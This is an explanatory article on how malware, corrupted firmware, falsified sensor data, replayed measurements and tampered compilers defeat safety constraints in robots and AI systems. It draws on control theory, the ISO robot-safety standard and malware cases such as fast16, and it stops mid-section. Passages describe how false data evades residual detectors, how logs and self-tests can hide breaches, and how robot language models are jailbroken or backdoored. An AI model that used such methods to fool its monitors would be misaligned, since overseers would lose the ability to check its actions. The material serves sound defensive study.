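# How Malware and Corrupted Firmware Can Defeat the Safety Constraints of AI Systems and Robots

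## What must be intact for a machine's safety rule to hold?

A safety constraint is a rule that limits what a machine may do, such as the speed limit on a robot arm or a chatbot's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Under the definition used by VTT, Finland's technical research centre, designers must enforce safety constraints to prevent hazards and losses. Enforcement depends on sensors, programs, stored numbers and motors, and anyone who alters one of them may make the machine break the rule without changing its goals or the wording of the rule.

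Malware is code that someone writes or plants to do harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of it, and several cover firmware as well as ordinary software. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device, such as a camera or motor controller, that starts the device and runs its hardware. Three definitions in NIST's *firmware* entry describe programs, typically in read-only memory, that cannot change while they run, which makes firmware sound more permanent than it is. Another definition in the entry mentions flash memory, which a manufacturer or an intruder can rewrite between one start and the next.

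A compromise is an unauthorised change to a system's software, data or settings, or unauthorised control over them. NIST's *compromise* entry also includes the disclosure of secrets, but a leaked password does not affect a machine's speed limit until someone uses it to change something. A compromise destroys integrity, the property that code or data is unaltered from what its authorised maker released. NIST's *system integrity* entry covers manipulation that is "intentional or accidental", and its *data integrity* entry covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. For systems that learn, the engineers' association IEEE notes that data integrity now extends to the training data and the model's parameters.

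### Where a machine keeps its constraints

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes an imaginary household robot whose owner tells it to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given spot. Such a robot could have safety constraints in at least seven places. The examples below do not describe a real product.

| Where the constraint sits | Example in the cup-washing robot | What would have to change for it to fail |
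|---|---|---|
| Trained dispositions in the weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves | The model declines to hand a knife to a child | The weights, or the training data that produced them |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a language model | "Leave knives alone while a child is in the room" | The text, or the program that passes it to the model |
| Input and output filters | A program rejects a plan that mixes incompatible cleaning agents | The filter's rules, the scene description it receives, or the code that calls it |
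| Permission checks | Only a technician can open maintenance mode | The list of permissions, the identity check, or the code that consults them |
| Controller limits | A maximum grip force, and a maximum arm speed near the sink | The stored number, the measurement it applies to, or the comparison between them |
| Separate safety function, a dedicated mechanism that brings the machine to a safe state | A contact sensor and its own circuit cut power to the arm | That mechanism's own sensor, logic or switch |
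| Mechanical stop | A metal block ends the elbow's travel | The metal, through wear or because someone removes it |

Malware cannot remove a metal block, but the physical safeguards in the bottom rows cannot enforce every rule. A rule about cleaning agents, for example, has to be in software that holds some description of whether a bottle contains bleach or vinegar. Rules written in language can refer to the bottle's contents, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in learning robots, that text-based guardrails do not establish whether a movement respects the robot's joints, its surroundings or its hardware. They regard mechanical interlocks as still necessary underneath the newer protections.

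Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, a plan checker that uses a second language model, cut off from the user's messages, to turn standing rules into prohibitions that fit the current scene. If a person occupies one region of the floor, the rule against harming anyone becomes a ban on entering that region. In tests with RoboPAIR, an automated method for getting a robot's language model to produce harmful plans, RoboGuard cut the attacks' success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. Attacks that adapted to the checker succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of cases. This is strong protection against attacks through words, but it depends on an accurate description of the scene. If the description puts the person in the wrong region, the checker will ban the wrong region even though its own code is intact.

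### The enforcement chain

One rule for the cup-washing robot is that its gripper must keep a set distance from any human hand. The rule depends on a series of steps, called its enforcement chain, and each step can fail in its own way.

A machine's safety rule depends first on its sensors. In a kitchen robot, cameras record the room, encoders measure joint angles and touch sensors register contact, each at its own rate and with its own noise and delay. A smear on the lens, a light that someone aims at the camera, or altered firmware inside the camera can cause a false reading.

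Software then combines the readings with stored knowledge into a single estimate of the present state, including where the cup and the hand are and how fast the arm is moving. This estimate can be wrong even when the readings are correct, for instance after a change to the calibration file that maps pixels to positions in the room. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on hazard analysis, treats a controller acting on an incorrect model of the physical process as a common source of accidents.

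Next, a trained model selects an action, such as reaching for the cup, and a check reviews it. If the model's weights have been altered, it can propose far more dangerous actions than the check's designers planned for. Altered weights do not by themselves defeat the distance rule, because the check comes after the model.

A system may check the whole plan first and then check each command. The second check is needed because the kitchen can change after the plan is made; for example, a hand may move in or the cup may slip. Gao and colleagues describe a design in which an independent checker withholds a command unless the estimate behind it is recent, and permission for a batch of movements expires after a time. An intruder can defeat this check by changing the limit, or by changing the program so that commands bypass the checker.

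The next step is acting, in which a controller turns the approved command into movement. Corrupted motor firmware takes effect at this step, after the last check. The final step is recording, and the log usually holds the estimate and the approved command because those are the data the computer has. An error made earlier can therefore be recorded as fact.

The robot repeats these steps in a loop, and its safeguards share parts. Gao and colleagues warn that one stale estimate can affect both planning and filtering. A planner and a filter that use the same estimate therefore count as only one safeguard against that failure, even if the design shows them as separate components.

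In their survey, Feng and colleagues describe three ways an attack can spread through such a system, each starting at a different step in the chain. False laser signals at a sensor can add a nonexistent obstacle to the robot's description of the scene, causing it to brake hard. An intruder in the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts, can issue a speed command that bypasses the planner. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in the weights, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the harm may occur long after the poisoning and far from where it happened. They present these as examples and leave a full classification as an open problem.

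### The true state and the estimated state

Control engineers write a rule of this kind as a function. Let x be the true state: the actual positions and speeds of the arm and the hand. Let d(x) be the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand, and D the distance that the rule demands. Then

h(x) = d(x) − D

and the rule requires h(x) ≥ 0 at every moment. The states that satisfy it form the safe set.

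Testing the present position alone is not enough for a moving arm, which may be within its limit and already too fast to stop. A common type of command filter therefore also restricts how quickly h may fall. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the hand the gripper may approach quickly; at the boundary the permitted rate of approach is zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to what the decision model proposed. A function h for which such commands always exist is a control barrier function, and the mathematics guarantees that a robot which starts in the safe set and obeys the filter will stay there.

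Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the guarantee requires perfect knowledge of the state, x. The robot has only an estimate, x̂ = x + e, where e is an error of unknown size, so it can test whether h(x̂) ≥ 0 but not whether the actual rule, h(x) ≥ 0, holds.

Suppose the estimate puts the hand farther from the gripper than it is, by δ. Then h(x̂) = h(x) + δ, and the test h(x̂) ≥ 0 passes in every state where h(x) ≥ −δ. The gripper can therefore come up to δ closer to the hand than the rule allows, even when the check runs correctly.

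Designers can allow for the error in the distance by adding a margin. If the error never exceeds a known bound ε, requiring h(x̂) ≥ ε ensures that the true distance is sufficient. Cosner and colleagues build a more general form of this margin into their filter. In simulation, it kept a two-wheeled vehicle inside its boundary despite a position error of 0.4 metres, while the uncorrected filter let the vehicle cross. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) analyses how the guarantee weakens as errors grow. The guarantee still holds for the original safe set when errors are small. For larger errors, up to a second limit, it covers only a larger set, h(x) ≥ −ξ for some positive ξ, which includes states that the designers had ruled out.

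Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested safety filters on a robot dog with an inaccurate position estimate. The estimate drifted, understating the distance the dog had covered by up to 18%, and the researchers added a 15-centimetre sideways error. A standard filter that treated the estimate as exact let the dog into the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten runs, while a filter with a learned margin had no violations in ten. The sample is small, but it is clear enough that the position error caused the violations, since nobody had tampered with the standard filter.

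The researchers had set the successful filter's error range, ε, to cover both the drift and the error they added. A defender may not be able to do the same, because an intruder who rewrites the estimator has no reason to stay within ε. Designers also cannot simply assume a very large error. In simulations by Rober and colleagues, filters designed to find one command safe for every possible state were slow to get around an obstacle and sometimes ran out of time, because the possible positions required conflicting directions.

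The safety rule can fail even with a good estimate, because the inequality does not guarantee that the command u′ the motors carry out is the command u the filter approved. If altered firmware doubles every speed it receives, the filter's proof does not apply to the robot's actual movement. The function h also depends on code and a stored value of D, so a smaller D in memory makes the robot test a different rule from the one its designers wrote. Gao and colleagues list further conditions, including a valid model of how the robot moves, consistent timing and a safe command that is feasible. A model that overstates the strength of the brakes violates the first of these, whether the cause is worn brake pads or an edited file.

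### Accident and attack

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidental faults and hazards, such as worn pads, while security specialists have dealt with deliberate attacks, such as edited files. Feng and colleagues note that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

Their example of a problem that belongs to both security and safety is an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker can shine a laser into the sensor to make obstacles appear or disappear, and a chance reflection can cause the same error. The two cases may be identical when written as x̂ and x, with the same error passing the same test and leading to the same collision. The attack is a security incident because someone carried it out, but it is also a safety incident because someone may get hurt.

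An aircraft accident in 2008 involved the same gap between x̂ and x without any attacker. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020), a set of slides on a method for finding unsafe control actions, describes how a tyre explosion damaged landing-gear sensors on a Learjet 60 during a rejected take-off in South Carolina. The computer registered the aircraft as airborne, so it did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. The accident destroyed the aircraft. Thomas cautions that many factors contributed, but his main point is that the control system operated exactly as its designers intended. Malware that fed the computer the same false readings could have had the same result.

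Cases like this support treating safety and security as one field. *UMich Aero Lecture*, another slide set on the method, defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned loss, whether its causes are inadvertent or intentional, and so places security inside safety. That definition works well for tracing how a rule fails, but the cause still matters for prevention. A margin ε that engineers derive from years of ordinary sensor noise may not cover an attack, because an attacker can choose the size of the error, when it occurs, and which sensors to corrupt together. The repair also depends on the cause. Replacing a broken sensor fixes the problem, but if altered code produced the false reading, the new sensor will send its measurements to the same code.

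## How can a machine break a rule while its own records say it was kept?

A machine's log usually records the same estimate that its safety check used. After an injury, an investigator may therefore find a logged distance above the required minimum, a passed check and no alarm. This is a hidden failure, in which the safety constraint no longer works but the system's reports show nothing wrong.

A machine can break a rule while its records show compliance in five ways. The safety check can receive a false measurement. Someone can alter the limit it applies. The check can stop running or pass every reading. It can work correctly and order a stop that the motors never carry out. Finally, the sensors can detect the breach, but a program can write a false record of it.

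### The distance that a robot arm must keep

An industrial arm is a better example than the cup-washing robot because a published standard contains the rule. Under speed and separation monitoring, a person and an arm share a space without a fence, and the arm slows or stops when the person comes too near. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign the monitoring to external observer systems in the workcell, the area around the robot.

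The formula for the minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that it filled a gap in the 2011 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, which did not cover people and robots working together. The current edition of that standard's second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), includes most of the specification's requirements. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The standard covers industrial workplaces and excludes household products, so it does not apply to the cup-washing robot.

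The required distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance that the person can cover before the arm is still. S_r is how far the arm travels before it reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes the two reaction terms as

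S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r T_r

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time.

Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s and an arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then needs 0.3 s and 0.20 m to stop. Let the three allowances C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.16 m. These are illustrative values, not the data of a real product. The rule then requires

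S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 1.10 m

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) take this walking speed from the specification for a person whose speed no sensor measures. It applies at separations above half a metre, and 2.0 m/s applies at smaller ones.

Without the allowances, the sum is 0.94 m, the combined distance the person and the arm can travel before the arm stops. If the stop begins when they are farther apart than that, they do not touch.

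### False inputs and altered limits

Suppose a person is 0.80 m from the arm, but altered firmware in the laser scanner adds 0.50 m to every reading. The check compares the 1.30 m reading with the 1.10 m limit and passes. It triggers a stop only when the reading falls to 1.10 m, at a true distance of 0.60 m. A person who keeps walking at 1.6 m/s will then reach the arm while it is still moving.

A casual test might not reveal the fault. A technician who approaches at 0.3 m/s moves 0.12 m while the arm moves 0.30 m, so the arm stops with 0.18 m to spare and the safety function seems to work.

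The program that checks the rule may be intact but receive altered data. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) lists the places where an intruder could alter the data of a robot that gets its plans from a language model. An intruder with sustained physical access can insert a device between a camera and the onboard computer without any software privileges on the robot. Someone near the wireless link can modify readings on their way to the server. Inspecting the robot's code would reveal neither attack.

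Altering the limit works on the other side of the comparison. If someone changes the stored stopping time from 0.3 s to 0.1 s, the person's term falls to 0.32 m and the requirement becomes

0.32 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.78 m

The scanner now correctly measures 0.80 m, and the check passes by two centimetres. The arm's real braking has not changed, so the person and the arm still need to be 0.94 m apart.

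These altered settings contradict each other. An arm limited to 1.0 m/s can travel at most 0.10 m in 0.1 s, yet the stored stopping distance is still 0.20 m. A program that tests the settings against each other would catch this, but a more careful intruder would lower both numbers. Comparing the settings with a copy from the day the arm entered service is safer, provided the intruder cannot access the copy.

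A low required distance would not look suspicious by itself either, because legitimate settings vary a good deal. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* used a small arm, a robot speed of 0.3 m/s and a hand speed of 0.8 m/s in its experiment, which gave a required distance of about 0.35 m. With a hand speed of 1.6 m/s and everything else the same, the required distance would be about 0.53 m. An engineer might have reasons for choosing either hand speed, and an intruder who changes 1.6 to 0.8 m/s in a settings file leaves a value that another laboratory chose openly.

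A setting can also weaken the rule without appearing in the formula. Bricher and Müller built an experimental system that finds people with a depth camera. Such cameras sometimes produce false readings close to zero, so the program discards every depth below a threshold. A threshold of a few centimetres is sensible, but if someone raised it to one metre, the program would discard readings from the people closest to the camera, who are in the most danger.

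Stored limits can become wrong without an intruder. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) says that heat, load weight, surface conditions and wear all change how a robot reacts and stops. In its worked example, the configured values require 1.90 m, so a measured separation of 2.0 m passes. Under the actual conditions, the clearance is about −0.86 m, which implies a true requirement of about 2.86 m. This error is larger than the one in the tampering example above, even though nobody changed the settings. The paper proposes comparing operational measurements with validated ranges for each value. This would also help against tampering, since a measured stopping time of 0.3 s contradicts a stored value of 0.1 s.

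The ISO standard has separate clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on verifying them, and the new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies". But verifying the parameters when the arm enters service cannot reveal a change someone makes a month later.

### Checks that do not run and stops that do not arrive

When the check is disabled, the arm keeps moving even though the scanner reads 0.80 m and the stored requirement is 1.10 m, because the program skips the comparison or ignores its result. Whether this failure is visible in the log depends on what the log records. If each entry contains the distance, the requirement and the verdict, the record contradicts itself, and anyone who repeats the comparison will find the fault. A log that records only verdicts may contain nothing but passes, and one that records only alarms will be empty, as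 it would be after a day without incidents.

A stop command can also fail after a correct check. The monitoring computer measures 1.10 m between the person and the arm, sends the command and records it, but the arm does not slow down. The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s and collide 0.42 s after the log entry.

This can happen even if the stop command is only delayed. If altered software holds it back for 0.1 s, the person and the arm move another 0.26 m closer together, more than the whole 0.16 m of allowances, and they touch before the arm has stopped. The log would still show a stop command sent at the right distance and apparently obeyed. Bricher and Müller stress that the safety calculation must use worst-case reaction times, including delays between computers, but a worst case measured on a healthy system doesn't include delay added by an intruder.

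*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system at NIST that tracked people with laser scanners but got the robot's position and velocity from the robot itself. The system sent its stop and restart commands to the robot's controller. Altered software in that controller could therefore misreport where the arm was and ignore the order to stop, even if the scanners and the monitoring program worked correctly.

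Wireless robots have a similar weakness. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the robot receives commands and sends back measurements over the same wireless link. Someone who controls the link could block a stop command and return a false report that the robot is standing still.

A false record can endanger people only indirectly, by hiding a breach that has some other cause, such as malware, an ordinary fault or an operator who switched off the monitoring to save time. The program that writes the log may record a distance of 0.80 m as 1.30 m, leave out an alarm or alter the time of an event, all without affecting the physical control of the arm.

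The table gives the log entry for each route in the example, and the independent evidence that would reveal the failure.

| Route | Entry in the arm's own log | What happened | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | Distance 1.30 m, required 1.10 m, pass | The person was 0.80 m away | A second sensor with its own wiring and software |
| Altered limit | Distance 0.80 m, required 0.78 m, pass | The requirement should have been 1.10 m | A separate copy of the original settings, or a measured stopping time |
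| Disabled check | "Pass", with or without the distances | Nothing compared 0.80 m with 1.10 m | The scanner's readings, recalculated on another computer |
| Command not carried out | Stop sent at 1.10 m | The arm continued at 1.0 m/s | Motor current, joint positions or video, recorded outside the controller |
| False record | Distance 1.30 m, required 1.10 m, pass | The scanner read 0.80 m and the arm kept moving | A copy of the scanner's messages, made before they reached the logging program |

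A false input and a false record can leave the same entry. An investigator can tell them apart by checking the copy of the scanner's messages. If it contains 1.30 m, the fault lies in the scanner or its cable, and if it contains 0.80 m, the fault lies in a later program. Without such a copy, the investigator may replace a working scanner.

### Why fault detectors can miss false data

Many machines have more sensors than they strictly need and use the extra readings to detect faults. A program estimates the machine's state from all the readings, calculates what each sensor should have read in that state, and subtracts that value from the actual reading. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual means that the readings are inconsistent with each other.

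Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot. Their subject was the electricity grid, where a control centre estimates the condition of the network from meters at many sites. They write the readings as

z = Hx + e

where x lists the n unknown quantities, z lists the m meter readings, e is measurement noise, and the matrix H expresses how each reading depends on the unknowns. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

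x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where the matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ to keep false alarms rare.

Now let an intruder add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If the list has the form a = Hc for some c, the new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

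The estimate has moved by c, which the intruder chooses, but the residual has not changed. Hc is exactly the change that accurate meters would show if the true state had moved by c. The false readings are therefore as consistent with each other as the true ones were, and no threshold can separate them.

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and both read 10. The estimate is their average, 10, so both residuals (each reading minus the estimate) are zero. If someone adds 3 to one sensor's reading, the readings are 13 and 10, the estimate is 11.5, and the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5, which a detector can pick up. If someone adds 3 to both readings, the estimate is 13 and the residuals are zero again, so the detector finds nothing.

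A third sensor helps only if the intruder cannot reach two of the three. Suppose two corrupted sensors read 13 and the third correctly reads 10. The average is 12 and the residuals are 1, 1 and −2, so the correct sensor has the largest residual. Liu and colleagues describe a standard procedure that removes the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test. Here it would remove the only true reading, and the remaining two would agree perfectly. Power engineers already knew that errors which occur together can make a good meter look faulty, and had developed more elaborate methods to identify the bad readings. But those methods begin with the same residual test, so they do not help when the false data leave the residual unchanged.

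To exploit the blind spot, an intruder must know H, which in a grid means the current layout and electrical properties of the network. The layout changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and this information is normally available only in well-protected control centres. The intruder must also control enough meters, or the computers that handle their readings. An intruder who controls more than m − n meters can always find a suitable list of false amounts. With fewer, whether such a list exists depends on which meters the intruder controls.

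In practice far fewer may suffice, because each meter depends on only a few parts of the network, so an attacker can keep false readings consistent by changing only nearby meters. In simulations of a standard test network with 1,122 meters, changing one chosen quantity by a chosen amount required 10 compromised meters in most cases. The main barriers are the knowledge and access an attack requires, not the calculation, since an ordinary PC needed about 110 milliseconds to find one undetectable combination of false readings that involved only four meters.

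Liu and colleagues caution that their result uses a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate in large networks, and that experienced grid operators may notice something odd. The exact cancellation also does not carry over to every robot, because a camera image depends on the scene in a far more complicated way than a meter reading depends on a voltage. But robots share the underlying weakness that a consistency test measures only whether readings agree with one another. An intruder inside the control computer does not need H, because they can change the estimate after the residual test has finished.

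An intruder can also hide a false reading within the noise that the detector tolerates. Suppose two scanners measure the distance to the person, both should read 0.80 m, and the alarm sounds when the combined size of the residuals exceeds 0.10 m. If an intruder adds δ to one scanner's reading, the residuals are δ/2 and −δ/2, and their combined size is δ/√2. The alarm stays silent up to δ = 0.14 m, at which point the estimated distance is wrong by 0.07 m. Liu and colleagues call the general version of this a generalized false data injection attack, and found in simulation that it can succeed where exact cancellation is impossible.

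The alarm threshold therefore limits the undetected error to a known amount, here 0.07 m, as long as the intruder controls only one scanner. Designers can use that limit to set a safety margin. A tighter threshold permits a smaller margin but causes more false alarms. If the intruder controls both scanners, the undetected error has no upper limit.

How the program combines the readings matters as much as the test. In the original example, one scanner reads 1.30 m and the other reads 0.80 m. Their average, 1.05 m, is below the required 1.10 m, so the arm stops even if nobody notices the disagreement. A large enough false reading would raise the average above the limit and keep the arm moving. If the program always used the smaller distance, an intruder would have to corrupt both scanners to do this.

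### Replayed measurements and secret test signals

An intruder can sometimes deceive a controller by replaying old, genuine readings instead of calculating false ones. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) studies an intruder who records a system's measurements while it runs steadily, then feeds the recording to the controller while disturbing the system. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, used this method.

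The recording came from the real machine, so it contains realistic noise and is consistent with the machine's physics. The intruder must be able to read and replace the sensor data, but needs no mathematical model of the machine. Mo and Sinopoli found that detection depends on how the controller and its estimator behave together. In some systems the mismatch between the recording and the present estimate grows until it sets off the alarm, while in others it dies away and the alarm rate returns to the usual false-alarm rate.

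One defence against replayed measurements is to add a small random signal to the controller's commands. The controller keeps a copy of the signal, whose effect should appear in the measurements shortly afterwards. A recording contains the effects of an earlier signal, which do not match those of the current one.

If a controller nudges a resting arm by +1, −1, +1 and +1 mm, live joint sensors will show those four nudges. A recording might show −1, −1, +1 and −1 mm, so the first and last readings wouldn't match. Real sensors are noisy, so a detector has to collect many readings. It can multiply each nudge by the corresponding measurement and average the products. The average will be near 1 for live data and near 0 for a recording. If the typical noise is 3 mm, three times the size of a nudge, about 400 readings are enough to tell the two apart reliably.

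At 100 readings a second, that takes four seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.4 m in that time, and the rule in the separation example must act within 0.4 s. Such a test can reveal replayed data, but it may be far too slow to prevent the first injury. Larger nudges would shorten the delay but make the arm less precise. Mo and Sinopoli treat this as a trade-off between detection and the quality of control.

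A test signal also has to affect the sensor whose data are in doubt. Nudging the arm proves little about a scanner that watches the floor for people, and an intruder could feed that scanner's computer a recording of an empty room. Bricher and Müller put a lamp in the camera's view to measure how long the vision system took to respond after the robot controller switched the lamp on. A lamp that flashes in an unpredictable pattern could also test whether a camera's images are live, since an old recording would contain the wrong flashes.

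Two kinds of intruder can pass the test. Someone who has altered the controller can read the secret signal and add the expected response to the false data. Someone who adds a constant to live measurements can pass without knowing the test exists, because it checks whether data are fresh, not whether they are accurate. In the scanner that reads 0.50 m too far, today's flashes or movements still appear at the right moments, and only the distance is wrong.

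### What no monitor can detect

A better detector may not solve all of these cases. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2013) works out the limits of detection for machines that follow linear equations. Its assumptions favor the monitor, which knows the equations exactly and receives measurements without noise.

Let y(x₁, u, t) be the measurements at time t when the machine starts in state x₁ and an intruder applies the disturbance u. The attack is undetectable if some other starting state x₂ exists such that

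y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The right-hand side describes a machine that is not under attack. If such a machine could have produced the same measurements as an attacked one, no monitor that has only those measurements can distinguish between them. In the separation example, a corrupted scanner with a person at 0.80 m gives the same reading as an uncorrupted scanner with a person at 1.30 m.

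The condition covers the whole history of the measurements, which helps the defender. The residual test for the grid checks one moment at a time, so a monitor that follows readings over time can find attacks that the test misses. If the scanner's error jumps from zero to 0.50 m between two readings 0.05 s apart, the person appears to have moved away at 10 m/s, which is impossible. But if an intruder introduces the same error gradually over one second, the person appears to step back at 0.5 m/s, and the history looks ordinary too.

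Pasqualetti and colleagues treat detecting an attack and identifying its source as separate problems. If one scanner reads 1.30 m and the other reads 0.80 m, something is wrong, but the readings don't show which scanner to repair. A safety rule can still stop the arm whenever the scanners disagree. Anyone who can disturb one scanner can then halt the production line, which reduces output but keeps people away from a moving arm.

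The theory shows which attacks could remain hidden, but not how often intruders have the skill and access to carry them out. It still suggests that when the available measurements fit both a safe state and a dangerous one, further analysis of the same data cannot distinguish them, and the defender needs a measurement that the intruder has not compromised.

### A program's report on itself

The same difficulty arises when inspectors check software for tampering. Asking the system for its version number, running its self-test and reading back its firmware all depend on a program to respond, and that may be the program someone altered. Corrupted firmware can return a clean copy of the original when an inspector reads it back.

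*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, is the classic account of this problem. It describes a tampered compiler. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into the binary code that a computer runs. Thompson's compiler recognised the Unix login program and translated it wrongly, so that the result accepted an additional password known to him. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong.

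But they could find the trick by reading the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second alteration. With it, the compiler detected when it was compiling its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete both from the source. A programmer who inspected the clean source and rebuilt the compiler from it would still get a tampered compiler.

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects someone who runs untrusted code. He added that the same attack could target other programs that handle programs, or a processor's microcode, and that tampering is harder to find at lower levels. A well-made alteration in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". Firmware is also near the lowest level. A robot's safety program may pass every review and still run on a motor controller or processor that changes its effect.

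A passed self-test may be weak evidence that a controller is intact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder has altered a controller, and that an intact controller always passes its self-test. If an altered controller always fails, a pass shows that the controller is intact. If an altered one passes half the time, a pass lowers the chance of tampering from 10% to about 5%. If the intruder has made it always pass, the chance stays at 10%, so the test provides no information. A failed self-test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because an intruder has little reason to fake a failure.

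Some logs and self-tests are still useful. Accidental faults do not forge reports, and many intruders are careless or have access to only one part of a machine. A report's value depends on whether the change that broke the rule could also have altered the program that wrote the report. Attestation, in which a device sends an outside verifier signed evidence of the software it has loaded, is meant to put that program beyond the reach of such changes.

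*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) shows how a defender can check a compiler that someone else wrote. Thompson had concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, which would rule out nearly every modern machine. In Wheeler's method, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one, bit by bit. If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, so a programmer can look for malicious code by reading that source. The method works only if the build process gives the same output every time, the second compiler does not contain the same hidden alteration, and the defender makes the comparison on a computer that the intruder does not control.

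## What did malware do to safety and engineering systems in practice?

Security researchers have analyzed fast16, Stuxnet and Triton, three pieces of malware that interfered with engineering calculations, industrial controllers or safety equipment. The systems the malware attacked were not AIs and had no goals or training to corrupt, so their failures came only from altered code and data. A robot's speed limit and a chatbot's filter also consist of code and data, and can fail in the same ways.

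### fast16: false results from engineering software

fast16 is the oldest of the three and the last to come to light. Its main parts carry build dates from the summer of 2005, but the public first learned what it did in April 2026, from SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), a report by a US security firm.

The malware carried out its sabotage through a driver, a program that runs inside the core of the operating system. The driver changed the instructions of certain engineering programs as the computer loaded them from disk into memory. The files on disk stayed unchanged, so someone who compared them with clean originals on another computer would have found no difference. Most of the driver's 101 rewriting rules were for taking control of a program at the right moment. One inserted a block of arithmetic that scaled numbers in the program's internal tables.

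SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that fitted the rules. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The best matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, three engineering and simulation programs used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. SentinelOne could not identify every target. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another.

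The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and in most of its variants only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion, the inward blast that sets off one type of nuclear weapon. An infected computer would still have given correct results for other simulations, such as car crashes, and for test calculations with known answers, unless a test happened to meet the malware's conditions.

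Above that density, the malware lowered the pressure values that the program produced. In one attack on LS-DYNA, the reduction rose linearly from zero at 30 g/cm³ to 99% at 60 g/cm³, or about 3.3 percentage points per g/cm³. The error therefore reached 5% at about 31.5 g/cm³ and almost 10% at 33 g/cm³, the density in Symantec's test.

The larger these errors were, the more likely someone was to notice them. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, cites David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank. He said that errors of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual on a graph. By that measure, the attack was inconspicuous only in a narrow band of densities. Symantec also thinks an expert might have noticed, because the malware altered single values without changing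 related ones, which made the results inconsistent. The readings in the two-sensor example become inconsistent in the same way when an intruder alters only one sensor.

It is also unclear what the false results suggested to users. In Zetter's account, low pressures would have convinced engineers that a working design had failed. But in Symantec's test, the simulated material was more compressed than it should have been, and Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just anomalies.

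Repeating a calculation on another computer could fail to reveal an error caused by the fast16 malware. The malware could spread to other Windows computers on the same network if their administrator passwords were weak, and it would then cause the same error there. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne called this "the right wrong answer" in an interview for *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026). The malware did not spread beyond the network, so a computer outside it would have given a different answer.

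The users may have noticed a problem. The malware's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the target programs, and the malware's developers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

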